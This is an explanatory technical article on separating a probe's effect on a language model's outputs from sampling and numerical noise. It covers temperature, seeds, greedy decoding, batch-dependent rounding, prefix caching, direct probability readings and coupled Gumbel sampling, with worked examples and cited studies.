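# Telling a probe's effect on a language model from sampling noise by resampling across seeds and temperatures

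## What counts as a probe changing a model, and what else makes outputs differ?

A large language model writes text one fragment at a time. At each step it computes how probable each possible next fragment is, and the software around it picks one, usually with some randomness, so the same model can give different answers to the same input. Researchers often interrupt this process to measure something, for instance by asking the model how confident it is or by altering the numbers inside the network while it runs. A probe is any measurement step that could alter what the model does next. When an answer after a probe differs from an answer without one, the probe may have caused the difference, or the model may have varied anyway. To find out which, a researcher draws many outputs with and without the probe and compares them. Interpreting that comparison requires knowing where in the process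 differences can arise.

### How a language model produces text

Models read and write tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. For each token of the input, the network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. From the activations at the last position it then computes one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The decoder, the part of the software that selects tokens, divides these scores by a number called the temperature and converts them into probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of token i is

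p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature widens the gaps between scores and concentrates probability on the top token, while a high one spreads it out. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work this through for a customer-support system with only four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 2.0 |
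|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask to clarify | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The decoder then lays the probabilities end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, draws a random number in that interval and takes the token whose segment contains it. A draw of 0.80 selects "look up order" at temperature 0.5, "escalate case" at 1.0 and "ask to clarify" at 2.0. The number comes from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm whose entire sequence of numbers is determined by a starting value called the seed. A decoder can also skip the draw and always take the most probable token. "Temperature zero" usually means this method, called greedy decoding, because the temperature formula does not allow division by zero.

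The model adds the chosen token to the input and repeats the process, so one draw can change much of the answer. If two runs pick different tokens at the fifth step, they compute the sixth from different texts and may never converge again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences of just twenty tokens. That is too many to list with their probabilities, so researchers have to learn about the distribution by sampling from it.

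With fixed weights (the numbers a model learned in training), a fixed input and exact arithmetic, the network computes the same next-token probabilities every time, and chance enters only when the decoder draws a token. The same holds for models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Hydari and Iqbal point out that varied reasoning across runs may only reflect more draws over a longer text, and does not imply that the network took a random path internally. Real computing services depart slightly from exact arithmetic, but the principle is still useful for studying probes. To change the next-token probabilities, a probe has to change the text the network works from or the computation it performs on that text.

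### Reading, asking and altering

Some measurements do neither. A readout is a score that a researcher computes from activations without altering them. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, built readouts for four states, including "wellbeing" and "focus", in eight models. For each state, they had the model answer neutral questions under two opposite instructions, such as to be happy or to be sad, and averaged the activations under each. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gave them a direction in activation space. The score at any token is the dot product of its activations with that direction, which measures how far they point that way. Computing the score changes nothing in the network, so the next-token probabilities stay the same. Researchers usually call a readout a "linear probe", but it is not a probe in the sense defined above.

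A readout also gives little evidence about what drives the model's behaviour. *Representation Without Control* (2026) stresses that a direction can encode information about a variable without controlling the model's choices. This is one reason researchers go on to intervene.

The simplest intervention is to ask the model a question. Martorell and Bianchi also inserted a message asking the model to rate how happy it was from 0 to 9. An inserted question changes the context, which is all the text from which the model computes its next token. Through attention, which combines information from different positions, every later token can depend on the question, and also on the model's reply if the reply stays in the conversation. The question and the reply can have separate effects. A readout taken after a question measures a state that the question may have helped produce. Martorell and Bianchi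 found that rating questions shifted the states they asked about.

Earlier text clearly can matter a great deal, but how much is harder to say. In *Beyond the Final Prompt*, Tannenbaum (2026), who works at the firm Aiso, took 180 conversations and had a model answer the final user message twice, once with the earlier turns and once without them. In an estimated 44.7% of cases (weighted, 95% interval 33.8% to 56.1%), a second model judged that the two answers differed in a way that could change what the user does. But Tannenbaum generated only one answer per condition, so the figure includes an unknown share of differences that would also have appeared between two answers to the same input. Deleting a whole conversation is also a much bigger change than adding one question, since it can remove information such as the user's budget or goal.

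An activation intervention changes a model's internal activations directly. In the most common form, activation steering, the researcher adds a vector to the activations at some layer while the model is running. The original activations h become h + αv, where v is a direction and α is the chosen strength. The weights stay the same, and the remaining layers process the altered activations to produce the next-token probabilities, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes. The input text also stays the same. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) relies on this property, because a model's report of an intervention cannot have come from an input that shows no trace of it.

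Editing a model's internal representations can change what it writes next, even when the text so far stays the same. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) trained models to keep a written record of a system that moves between states by known rules, then changed the internal representation of one recorded state without changing the record itself. The models continued from the edited state, and their continuations changed appropriately when the next operation changed. The paper cautions that not every edit that changes behaviour works this way, and that some may only push the model towards a particular output.

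Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, describe prompting as adding token representations and steering as modifying existing ones. They prove that, under certain conditions, a suitable change to one existing token gives exactly the same output from an attention head (one of the many units that carry out attention) as adding a new token to the prompt. The proof covers a single head at a single layer with the rest of the context held fixed, and Zhu and Zhu do not claim that whole models behave equivalently. Still, the result is a reason to measure the effects of prompting and steering in the same way, at the output.

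### The probe effect as a difference between distributions

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) gives a definition that suits both inserted questions and activation interventions. It treats a model as a system S that, at a given decoding setting, assigns each input x a probability distribution S(x) over possible outputs. The model's sensitivity to a change is a non-negative discrepancy d between two such distributions. An inserted question changes the input from x to x′, so the comparison is d(S(x), S(x′)). An activation intervention keeps the input but changes the system from S to S′, so the comparison is d(S(x), S′(x)).

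The probe effect is the difference between the model's output distributions with and without the probe. If the two distributions are the same, the probe has no effect, even if two particular answers differ.

Researchers often compare the mean of one score, such as a rating or the rate of correct answers, between the two conditions. This is simpler than comparing complete texts, but it can miss changes in how the scores are distributed. A model that always rates its confidence at 5 has the same mean as one that gives 1 half the time and 9 the other half. Comparing complete texts can pick up differences that don't matter. Rauba and colleagues give the example of two medical answers that recommend the same radiation therapy in different words. The two texts have different probabilities, but a doctor would treat them as the same recommendation. A study therefore has to settle in advance which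 differences count.

Suppose a model either approves or declines a request. It approves with probability 0.70 when given the request alone, and with probability 0.75 when a researcher first asks it to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. These numbers are invented to illustrate a small shift, which a researcher could easily miss or think they saw when there was none. Because there are only two outcomes, the approval probability fully describes each distribution, and the probe effect on the approval rate is 0.75 − 0.70 = 0.05, or five percentage points. The researcher can't observe either probability directly, only individual approvals and refusals.

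The definition should include the decoding setting because it can hide a probe's effect. Suppose the decision depends on a single token, "approve" or "decline", and "approve" is more likely both with and without the question. Under greedy decoding the model would approve every time in both conditions, so the two output distributions would be identical even though the question had shifted the token probabilities.

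### Activations, the next answer and later turns

"The probe changed the model" can mean that the probe changed the model's activations, its next answer, or its behaviour later in the conversation. Evidence for one of these changes is not evidence for the others.

A change in activations is the easiest kind of change to show and the least informative. Steering changes activations by definition, and an inserted question almost certainly changes them too, because it gives the network different text to process. But these changes may not affect the answer. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal computation of eight models and asked them whether anything had changed. None answered better than chance. Yet in the two models for which Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the intervention, a linear readout of the activations detected it with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy,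 where guessing would give 50%. Ferrara scores task performance, sensitivity to the intervention and the ability to report it as separate outcomes, because they need not occur together.

"The next answer" also needs a precise definition, because a model's confidence can change while its answer stays the same. One of Ferrara's models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the same yes-or-no report in every trial that could be scored, but its confidence in that report was lower when its activations had been altered. The confidence separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647, where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. A researcher who recorded only the word would have found no effect. In the invented example, the target is the approval decision that follows the confidence question, and a change in how the model phrases its approval would not count.

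An effect can last into later turns only if something carries it there, most obviously text that stays in the conversation. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested this in 22 models with pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and then whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong wrote the first answer into the conversation, as "Yes" in one version and "No" in the other, and measured the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities) of "Yes" against "No" on the second question. Changing that single token shifted the second answer. When Armstrong removed a single direction from the activations, at most 17% of the shift remained in any model.

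This evidence is unusually clean because Armstrong read the probabilities directly instead of estimating them from samples, which rules out sampling noise. However, the experiment compares two answers to a question already asked, so it does not show what would have happened if nobody had asked. Armstrong also chose the model's first answer, so the result does not show how often the model's own replies would push it in either direction.

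Steering can also outlast its application, at least within one response. Zhu and Zhu altered activations over a short span starting at the last token of the prompt, sometimes at that token alone, and then let the model continue without further changes. In tasks where the model first reasoned through a mathematics problem, the intervention still influenced how it formatted the final answer. Their experiments do not show whether the altered activations carried the effect forward or the first few generated tokens did so by becoming context for the rest.

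Researchers can also design a study so that a probe's effect can't persist. Martorell and Bianchi asked their rating questions at every turn but never added the questions or the ratings to the conversation, so no later turn could depend on them. In the invented example, the confidence question stays in the context when the model decides. If the researcher deleted the question and the rating first, the model would decide from its original input and the approval probability would return to 0.70.

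### What else makes outputs differ

A probe competes with several other explanations for any difference between two outputs, all of which can be seen in the approval example:

- Token sampling alone makes the unprobed model decline the same request in about three runs out of ten.
- A new seed starts a different stream of random numbers and so gives a different draw from the same distribution.
- A change of temperature alters the distribution itself, as in the customer-support table.
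- A rewording of the request gives the model a different input, and with it possibly a different probability of approval, even if a human reader would see no difference in meaning.
- Items, the individual tasks or questions in a study, differ among themselves, so the model might approve one request almost always and another hardly ever.
- Computing hardware and the way a server groups requests can change the rounding of the arithmetic, which occasionally tips a near tie between two tokens.

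Variation from these sources can be as large as the effect under study. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), Google's Gemini model answered a media survey as 1,144 invented people. The researchers ran the questionnaire three times in its normal order to measure how much the results varied on their own, and compared these runs with answers given in random order. The normal runs differed from each other by at most 2.8 percentage points. Random order shifted four of five usage rates by more than that. The fifth, for metaverse use, also shifted by a statistically significant amount, but by no more than the normal runs differed from each other.

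## Why does comparing one probed output with one unprobed output mislead?

The simplest way to look for a probe effect is to run the model once without the probe and once with it, then compare the answers. Rauba and colleagues describe this approach as common but object that each answer is a single draw from a distribution, so the two could have differed even if the probe had no effect. How much this matters depends on how often two answers differ when nothing has changed, which is easy to calculate.

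### How often two runs disagree by chance

Let p_i be the probability that the model gives output i. Two independent runs both give output i with probability p_i². Adding these up over all outputs gives the chance that the runs agree, and what remains is the chance that they disagree:

D = 1 − Σ_i p_i²

In the approval example, two unprobed runs agree with probability 0.70² + 0.30² = 0.58, so they disagree 42% of the time.

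If one run follows the confidence question, its output comes from a different distribution, with probabilities q_i, and the chance of disagreement becomes 1 − Σ_i p_i q_i. This is 1 − (0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25) = 0.40. The question has a real effect, yet the probed and unprobed runs disagree slightly less often than two unprobed runs do, because the question pushes the model further towards the answer it already favoured. The full set of outcomes looks like this:

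| Unprobed run | Probed run | Probability if the question has no effect | Probability with the real shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | 0.49 | 0.525 |
| Approves | Declines | 0.21 | 0.175 |
| Declines | Approves | 0.21 | 0.225 |
| Declines | Declines | 0.09 | 0.075 |

Only 0.225 of the 0.40, or 56% of the disagreements, point in the direction of the shift. The other 44% suggest that the question made the model less willing to approve. A researcher who inferred the direction of the effect from one disagreement would do little better than chance.

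Collecting more pairs and counting how many disagree doesn't help much either. The rate of disagreement between conditions exceeds the average rate within conditions by ½ Σ_i (p_i − q_i)², where p_i and q_i are the probabilities of answer i with and without the probe. Two probed runs disagree 37.5% of the time and two unprobed runs 42%, for an average of 39.75%. A probed and an unprobed run disagree 40% of the time, only a quarter of a percentage point more. Halving the shift would cut that excess to a quarter of its size. Counting disagreements separately by direction is more useful, because the rates in the two directions differ by 0.225 − 0.175 = 0.05, which is the whole shift in the approval rate.

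Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, measured D on commercial services. Suzuki asked seven models, each through two providers' interfaces, whether documents about blood glucose meters met a stated requirement, and sent each of 70 prompts five times in one day. Averaged over prompts, the chance that two runs gave different verdicts ranged from 0 to 0.137 across the fourteen services. On the service with the highest figure, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna through Microsoft's Azure, the verdict changed on 18 prompts and never on the other 52, so two runs disagreed about half the time on those 18. A researcher who tried a probe on one of those 18 prompts could easily have mistaken this variation for an effect of the probe.

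For longer outputs, D is close to 1. If a model had 1,000 equally likely answers, two runs would differ 99.9% of the time, so a difference between two texts would be almost no evidence that a probe had an effect. Scoring the texts helps, but single scores are noisy too. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, collecting 100 answers from each model to each of ten prompts. Repeats with the same model and prompt accounted for 33.7% of the variance in the number of ideas, while differences between prompts accounted for 4.2%. Comparing one answer per prompt would therefore have mostly measured noise. Sampling noise also inflates flip rates under paraphrase, the share of answers that change when a researcher rewords the input, if there is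 only one answer per wording.

### Why a large difference need not have a large cause

Two long answers can differ greatly by chance, because a single different token can be enough to make two runs diverge for good. The amount of text that differs is therefore a poor measure of the size of the cause. Suppose that two runs whose texts still match choose the same next token 99% of the time. After 100 tokens the texts still match in 37% of cases (0.99^100), and after 500 tokens in fewer than 1%.

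Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times under greedy decoding and generating 1,000 tokens each time. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". In total there were 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times, so two answers picked at random would differ more than nine times in ten. The prompt, model and temperature were the same in every run, and the differences came from rounding error in the arithmetic.

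Sampling can make outputs differ more when a model reasons before answering because, as *M-GATE* (2026) points out, an early divergence can compound over a long chain of thought. The final answers may still agree. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking a graduate economics exam, DeepSeek's R1 received the same problem twice and gave the same correct answer with different derivations. If a confidence question had come before one of them, a reader comparing the derivations might have concluded that the question changed how the model thinks. To measure the effect of a particular sentence, researchers can regenerate the rest of the answer many times from that point, with and without the sentence.

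### Choosing which pair to show

The comparison misleads even more when a researcher draws several outputs and shows the most striking pair. Suzuki prints two answers that Claude Opus 5.5 gave on the same day to byte-identical requests. The model had to judge whether a document satisfied the requirement that a study include at least two meters and at least ten measurements per glucose level and meter. One answer was "Satisfied" and cited the device's precision studies, while the other was "Not satisfied" and cited different studies in the same document. The other three runs answered "Cannot determine". Suzuki shows the pair to explain how the study compares runs, but if a probe had preceded the second request, the pair would have looked like strong evidence of a probe effect.

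The approval example shows how little evidence such a pair provides. Suppose the researcher draws ten unprobed and ten probed outputs and wants to show that the question makes the model more willing to approve. The researcher needs one unprobed refusal and one probed approval, and the chance of finding both is 97.2% whether the real shift exists or the question does nothing. A rival who believes that the question makes the model less willing needs an unprobed approval and a probed refusal, and will find both 94% of the time even though the real shift is in the opposite direction.

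Rare outputs are especially easy to mistake for effects of a probe. If a model gives a hostile reply once in 100 runs whether or not it has been asked about its confidence, 300 probed runs have a 95% chance of containing at least one. When that reply is printed beside an ordinary unprobed one, the question seems to have caused the hostility. Haase and colleagues mention earlier work in which 100 answers from one model to one prompt ranged from the bottom quartile of creativity to the top, so a researcher could illustrate almost any claim about creativity from such a set. Once counts over all the runs have established a difference, examples are useful for showing what it looks like, but readers also need to know how many runs the researcher drew and how they picked the example.

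### Why greedy decoding is no cure

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but comparing one output per condition can still mislead because the output depends only on which token has the highest probability at each step, not on how high that probability is.

Greedy decoding therefore hides the shift from 0.70 to 0.75 when the decision rests on a single token, and it would hide even a shift from 0.51 to 0.99. On another request, the same question moves the approval probability from 0.49 to 0.51. The greedy model then always declines without the question and always approves with it, so this smaller shift looks like a complete reversal.

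Testing many requests only partly fixes this, because the number of greedy answers that flip depends on how many requests have approval probabilities near 0.5 as well as on the probe's effect. If the probabilities start out spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the question raises each by 0.05, about 5% of the answers will flip, which happens to match the shift. With the same increase, none will flip if the probabilities all start between 0.60 and 0.90, and all will flip if they all start between 0.46 and 0.49.

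When the model writes something before it decides, the greedy answer may not be the one it usually gives. Suppose its first token determines whether it discusses the risks of a request, with probability 0.55, or the benefits, with probability 0.45. It approves with probability 0.48 after discussing the risks and 0.97 after discussing the benefits, so overall it approves about 70% of the time (0.55 × 0.48 + 0.45 × 0.97). Greedy decoding, however, always discusses the risks and then declines. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, makes the general point that greedy decoding hides the model's uncertainty without removing it, and that over long reasoning it can lock in early choices that do not represent the wider range of answers.

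### Why outputs differ at temperature zero

Requesting greedy decoding (temperature zero) often doesn't make output repeatable either, partly because many services don't offer it and sample as usual instead. Of the fourteen services in Suzuki's study, eight rejected a request for temperature zero and ran at their default setting, and four accepted the value but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it. DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model also warns that setting the temperature has no effect, as *Wrong and More Confident* reports.

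The other reason is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because rounding wipes out the 0.1, but subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model computes each activation by adding up thousands of products. To save time, a graphics processor (GPU) may split a long sum into parts, add up each part and combine the results, and a different split changes the rounding.

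Servers process several users' requests in a batch, and the fastest way to split a sum depends on the batch size. The same request can therefore produce slightly different scores when the server is busy than when it is quiet. This usually doesn't change the text, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one scores higher.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded one such switch in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one answer, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another answer to the same question, after the same text, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. Rounding alone moved the probability of "know" by about three percentage points, not much less than the five-point shift in the approval example.

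Yuan and colleagues attribute the varying order of additions to parallel threads on the GPU, which run on an unpredictable schedule. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this explanation. It ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got results identical to the last bit, and it argues that nothing in a language model's normal forward pass (one run of the input through the network) depends on which thread finishes first. A user's answers vary, it says, because the batch size changes with the load on the server. To test this, the company wrote batch-invariant kernels, which are low-level GPU programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman came out identical. This is strong evidence that batch size was the cause, because a change aimed only at its effect on the order of additions removed all the variation.

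The dispute does not undermine the measurements by Yuan and colleagues, who deliberately varied the batch size and hardware. They ran four models under greedy decoding in twelve set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the mathematics test AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. In FP32, a 32-bit format that rounds much more finely, the standard deviation was zero. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. On the larger test MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points.

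The texts varied much more than the scores. More than 90% of that model's answers on MATH500 diverged somewhere across the twelve set-ups in BF16, against 2.2% in FP32. On AIME'24 in BF16, its answers to the same problem varied in length by an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. The average was about 211 tokens for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not reason at length, but Yuan and colleagues also capped its answers at 2,048 tokens, compared with 32,768 for the reasoning models.

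### Measurements on served models

*Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026) tested three commercial models on six exercise-planning scenarios, running each scenario 20 times per model at a requested temperature of zero. In 120 attempts each, GPT-4.1 produced 120 different texts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 84, and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 33. Even a changed comma counts as a new text, and the counts don't show how much of the variation came from rounding and how much from other differences in how the companies run their models.

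Decisions also change, though less often. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) used greedy decoding and altered only the load on a server running SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. The final answer changed on 33 of the 1,319 problems (2.5%) in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In Suzuki's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model that actually ran at temperature zero. Through Anthropic's own interface, its verdict changed on 4 of 70 prompts and its full text on 31. Through Amazon's, no verdicts and only two texts changed, so a researcher cannot predict the amount of variation from the model's name alone.

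Suzuki also ran a more controlled test on his own machine, sending the 70 prompts to the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B from eight senders at once. With batch-invariant kernels on, each prompt's outputs were identical. With them off, the text varied on 58 prompts and the verdict on five. Suzuki's company built the system that this test supports, but the comparison changes only one setting on one server, and the result fits the Feynman experiment.

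Prefix caching can also change a model's output. Many servers store the work they have done on the beginning of an input and reuse it when another request begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolated this practice from the effect of other users' requests and found that answers repeated token for token without the cache. Reusing stored work changes how many tokens the network processes in one pass, which changes the rounding. This can affect probe experiments because a probed and an unprobed input often share a long opening. If the researcher always runs the unprobed version first, only the probed version uses the cache, which could produce a difference that looks like a probe effect.

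Differences in timing can also be mistaken for a probe's effect. On every prompt, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict in all five of Suzuki's runs within each day. Between the two days, its verdict changed on one prompt through one of Google's interfaces and on two prompts through the other, although the model name stayed the same. The chance that two of its full texts differed was 0.01 to 0.09 within a day and 0.18 to 0.52 across days. A researcher who collected unprobed runs on Monday and probed runs on Tuesday would have attributed these changes to the probe. Alternating probed and unprobed runs spreads such changes over both conditions.

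Researchers who run models themselves can make outputs more repeatable, but this slows generation. The serving program SGLang now has a deterministic mode, which builds on the work of Thinking Machines Lab, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another serving program, took 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per output token. Their own system took 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time. Yuan and colleagues report that computing in FP32 instead of BF16 doubles memory use and running time.

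On a fully repeatable system, a difference between one probed and one unprobed greedy output shows that the probe changed the output, since nothing else differed. But it doesn't show how far the probabilities moved. If two tokens were nearly tied, adding a stray comma to the request might also have changed which one the model chose. Sampling many outputs measures the shift in probabilities and averages out much of the numerical noise. When Yuan and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.7, the standard deviation of the DeepSeek model's AIME'24 accuracy across set-ups in BF16 was 1.7 points with 16 runs per problem and 0.4 points with 64.

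### When one forward pass is enough

Researchers don't need to sample if they only want the next-token distribution and can read the probabilities directly. If the approval decision is one token, a single forward pass without the confidence question gives the probability of approval, 0.70, and a second pass with the question and a fixed reply gives the probability after the probe. The difference between the two contains no sampling noise. Armstrong measured the effect of a single "Yes" or "No" on a later answer this way. Researchers may have to add up the probabilities of several tokens that mean the same thing, such as "approve" with and without a capital letter.

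The model's own reply complicates this slightly. If the model rates its confidence and the rating stays in the conversation, the approval probability depends on which rating it gave. With r standing for the rating,

P(approve) = Σ_r P(r) × P(approve | r)

When the rating is a single digit from 0 to 9, the researcher can still calculate the overall approval probability exactly. One pass gives the probabilities of the ten ratings, and ten more give the approval probability after each rating. Averaging these approval probabilities, weighted by the probability of each rating, gives the 0.75 in the example. If the model writes a paragraph of reasoning before it decides, there are too many possible paragraphs to go through, so the researcher has to sample them. The researcher can read the approval probability at the end of each sampled paragraph instead of recording a single word.

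Direct readings of next-token probabilities still contain numerical noise. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts 50 times in BF16 alongside varying other requests and compared the next-token probabilities up to the point where the texts diverged. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly moved, while those between about 0.2 and 0.8 moved noticeably. This follows from the formula that turns scores into probabilities. When only two tokens compete, a small change δ in the gap between their scores changes each token's probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. A change of 0.1 in the gap moves a probability of 0.70 by about two percentage points, but a probability of 0.99 by only a tenth of a point.

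The effect of batch size on this noise is unsettled. Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones. But Fu and colleagues changed the other requests in the batch on one GPU, whereas Yuan and colleagues compared machines with different numbers of GPUs. For a shift as small as five points from a starting probability of 0.70, it is worth repeating each pass several times under the same conditions, or running it in FP32, before trusting the difference.

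## What do seeds and temperatures control, and can two runs share the same randomness?

A new seed gives another sample from the same output distribution, while a new temperature changes the distribution. A study should therefore average over seeds but report each temperature separately. A researcher who controls the random numbers can also use the same ones with and without the probe, which can remove much of the noise from the comparison.

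### Seeds as repeats

A seed's numerical value is arbitrary, and even adjacent seeds such as 42 and 43 start unrelated streams of random numbers. Suppose the unprobed model approves a request when the first number in the stream is below 0.70. If seed 42 produces 0.82, the model declines. A different generator might produce 0.31 from the same seed, and the model would then approve.

Seeds are therefore repeats, not experimental conditions. If a probe seems to have an effect under seed 1 but not under seed 2, there is no need to look for something special about seed 1. Fixing the seed can make a run reproducible, which helps in tracking down software errors, but the run still provides only one draw.

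Using one seed for every item can make every decision depend on the same random number. Suppose a researcher restarts the generator at seed 42 for each of 100 requests, the decision is always the first token, and the approval probability for every request is 0.70 without the confidence question and 0.75 with it. If the random number is 0.82, the model declines every request either way, and the question seems to have no effect. If the number is between 0.70 and 0.75, the model declines every request without the question and approves every request with it, so the effect seems to be 100 percentage points. Averaging over many seeds would give the right result, but 100 requests at one seed provide no more information than a single request, so each item and each repeat needs its own seed.

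In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) studied how models' advice on healthcare, salaries and the law changes when a prompt signals the user's race or gender, for instance through a name, a dialect or an explicit statement. They ran two open-weight models with seeds 0, 1 and 2 and recomputed their main results for each seed. In OLMo2-7B, the ratio of outcomes for Black-cued and White-cued prompts averaged 1.012, with a standard deviation of 0.015 across seeds. The average ratio therefore differed from 1, which would mean equal outcomes, by less than the standard deviation across seeds, but it combines results from different tasks and cues that sometimes went in opposite directions.

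Three seeds also give only a rough estimate of the noise. If the results are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation estimated from three values runs from about half the estimate to more than six times the estimate.

### When an interface offers no seed

A researcher can measure sampling noise without a seed, because each new call to the model draws another sample. But without a seed, the researcher can't replay a run or share randomness between runs.

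Tonneau and colleagues faced this situation with GPT-5.2, because OpenAI's interface did not let them set a seed. They ran the model once per condition in the main study, then measured its noise separately on a smaller set of prompts. For each of three tasks they took 150 prompts in each of eight conditions (seven kinds of cue and no cue) and sent every prompt five times at temperature 1, which made 18,000 calls. They then calculated the mean outcome for each condition in each of the five runs:

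| Task | Largest standard deviation of any condition's mean across five runs | Range of the eight condition means |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare (share of "yes") | 0.013 | 0.721 to 0.923 |
| Legal (share of "yes") | 0.021 | 0.270 to 0.383 |
| Salary (mean recommendation) | $676 | $81,700 to $93,600 |

The range across conditions was 5 to 18 times the standard deviation across runs, and Tonneau and colleagues conclude that sampling noise does not account for the effects of the cues. That conclusion looks right, but the ratios slightly overstate the evidence for it. Eight means would differ even if the cues did nothing, and the expected range of eight draws from a normal distribution is about 2.8 standard deviations. The legal task's ratio of 5.4 should therefore be compared with 2.8 rather than 1. It is still larger than noise would plausibly produce, especially since the table uses the noisiest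 condition in each task.

This procedure is easy to copy. A researcher studying the confidence question could send some of the requests several times each, alternating between versions with and without the question, and compare the shift between versions with the variation among repeats.

### Why the same seed gives little protection

Giving both runs the same seed sometimes holds the randomness fixed. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) compares different models on the same prompt and notes that, with a suitable implementation, using the same seed is enough to give them the same noise. The models all start generating at the same point, so the first random number is used to sample the first token of every answer.

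A probe often breaks this alignment. When a researcher asks for a confidence rating, the model has to generate the rating before it decides. Suppose that both runs start from seed 42, which produces 0.82 and then 0.31:

| Random number | Unprobed run | Probed run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | Declines | Rates its confidence |
| 0.31 | Begins to explain its refusal | Approves |

The answers differ because the two decisions used different random numbers, despite the shared seed. The question seems to have turned a refusal into an approval, but the probed run would also have refused if it had drawn 0.82, which is above 0.75.

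The same thing happens within longer answers whenever one run uses an extra token before reaching a comparable point. Some software also draws the random numbers for a whole batch from one generator, so the numbers a run receives depend on its place in the batch.

Even well-aligned random numbers can produce needless differences between outputs, because of how a decoder turns a number into a token. In the customer-support example at temperature 1, a draw of 0.80 selects "escalate case", whose segment runs from 0.637 to 0.839. Suppose a probe moves 0.10 of probability from the first option to the last without changing the probabilities of the two in between. Both middle segments shift down by 0.10, so the same draw now selects "ask to clarify", even though neither token's probability has changed.

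### Coupled sampling with Gumbel noise

Coupled sampling avoids both problems by assigning a random number to each token at each position, instead of taking numbers from a stream as they come. It usually relies on the Gumbel-max method. A Gumbel number is G = −ln(−ln u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. At each position the decoder draws a separate Gumbel number for every token in the vocabulary, adds it to that token's score and takes the token with the highest total:

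chosen token = the i with the largest z_i / T + G_i

The method then picks each token with exactly the probability that the temperature formula gives it, so the output distribution doesn't change. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof. According to Corvelo Benz and colleagues, the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, already works this way.

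To couple a probed run with an unprobed one, the researcher proceeds as follows:

1. Choose the point where the comparison starts, such as the first token after the request in the unprobed run and the first token after the confidence rating in the probed run. Number the positions from there. The rating itself gets separate noise.
2. For the first position, draw one Gumbel number for every token in the vocabulary.
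3. In each run, compute the token scores from that run's own text, divide them by the temperature and add the same Gumbel numbers.
4. In each run, take the token with the highest total and add it to that run's text.
5. Draw new Gumbel numbers for the next position and continue until both answers are complete.
6. Start again with new noise for the next pair.

Common restrictions on sampling, such as allowing only the k most probable tokens, fit this scheme. Ravfogel and colleagues treat them as part of calculating the scores, giving excluded tokens scores so low that they are never chosen.

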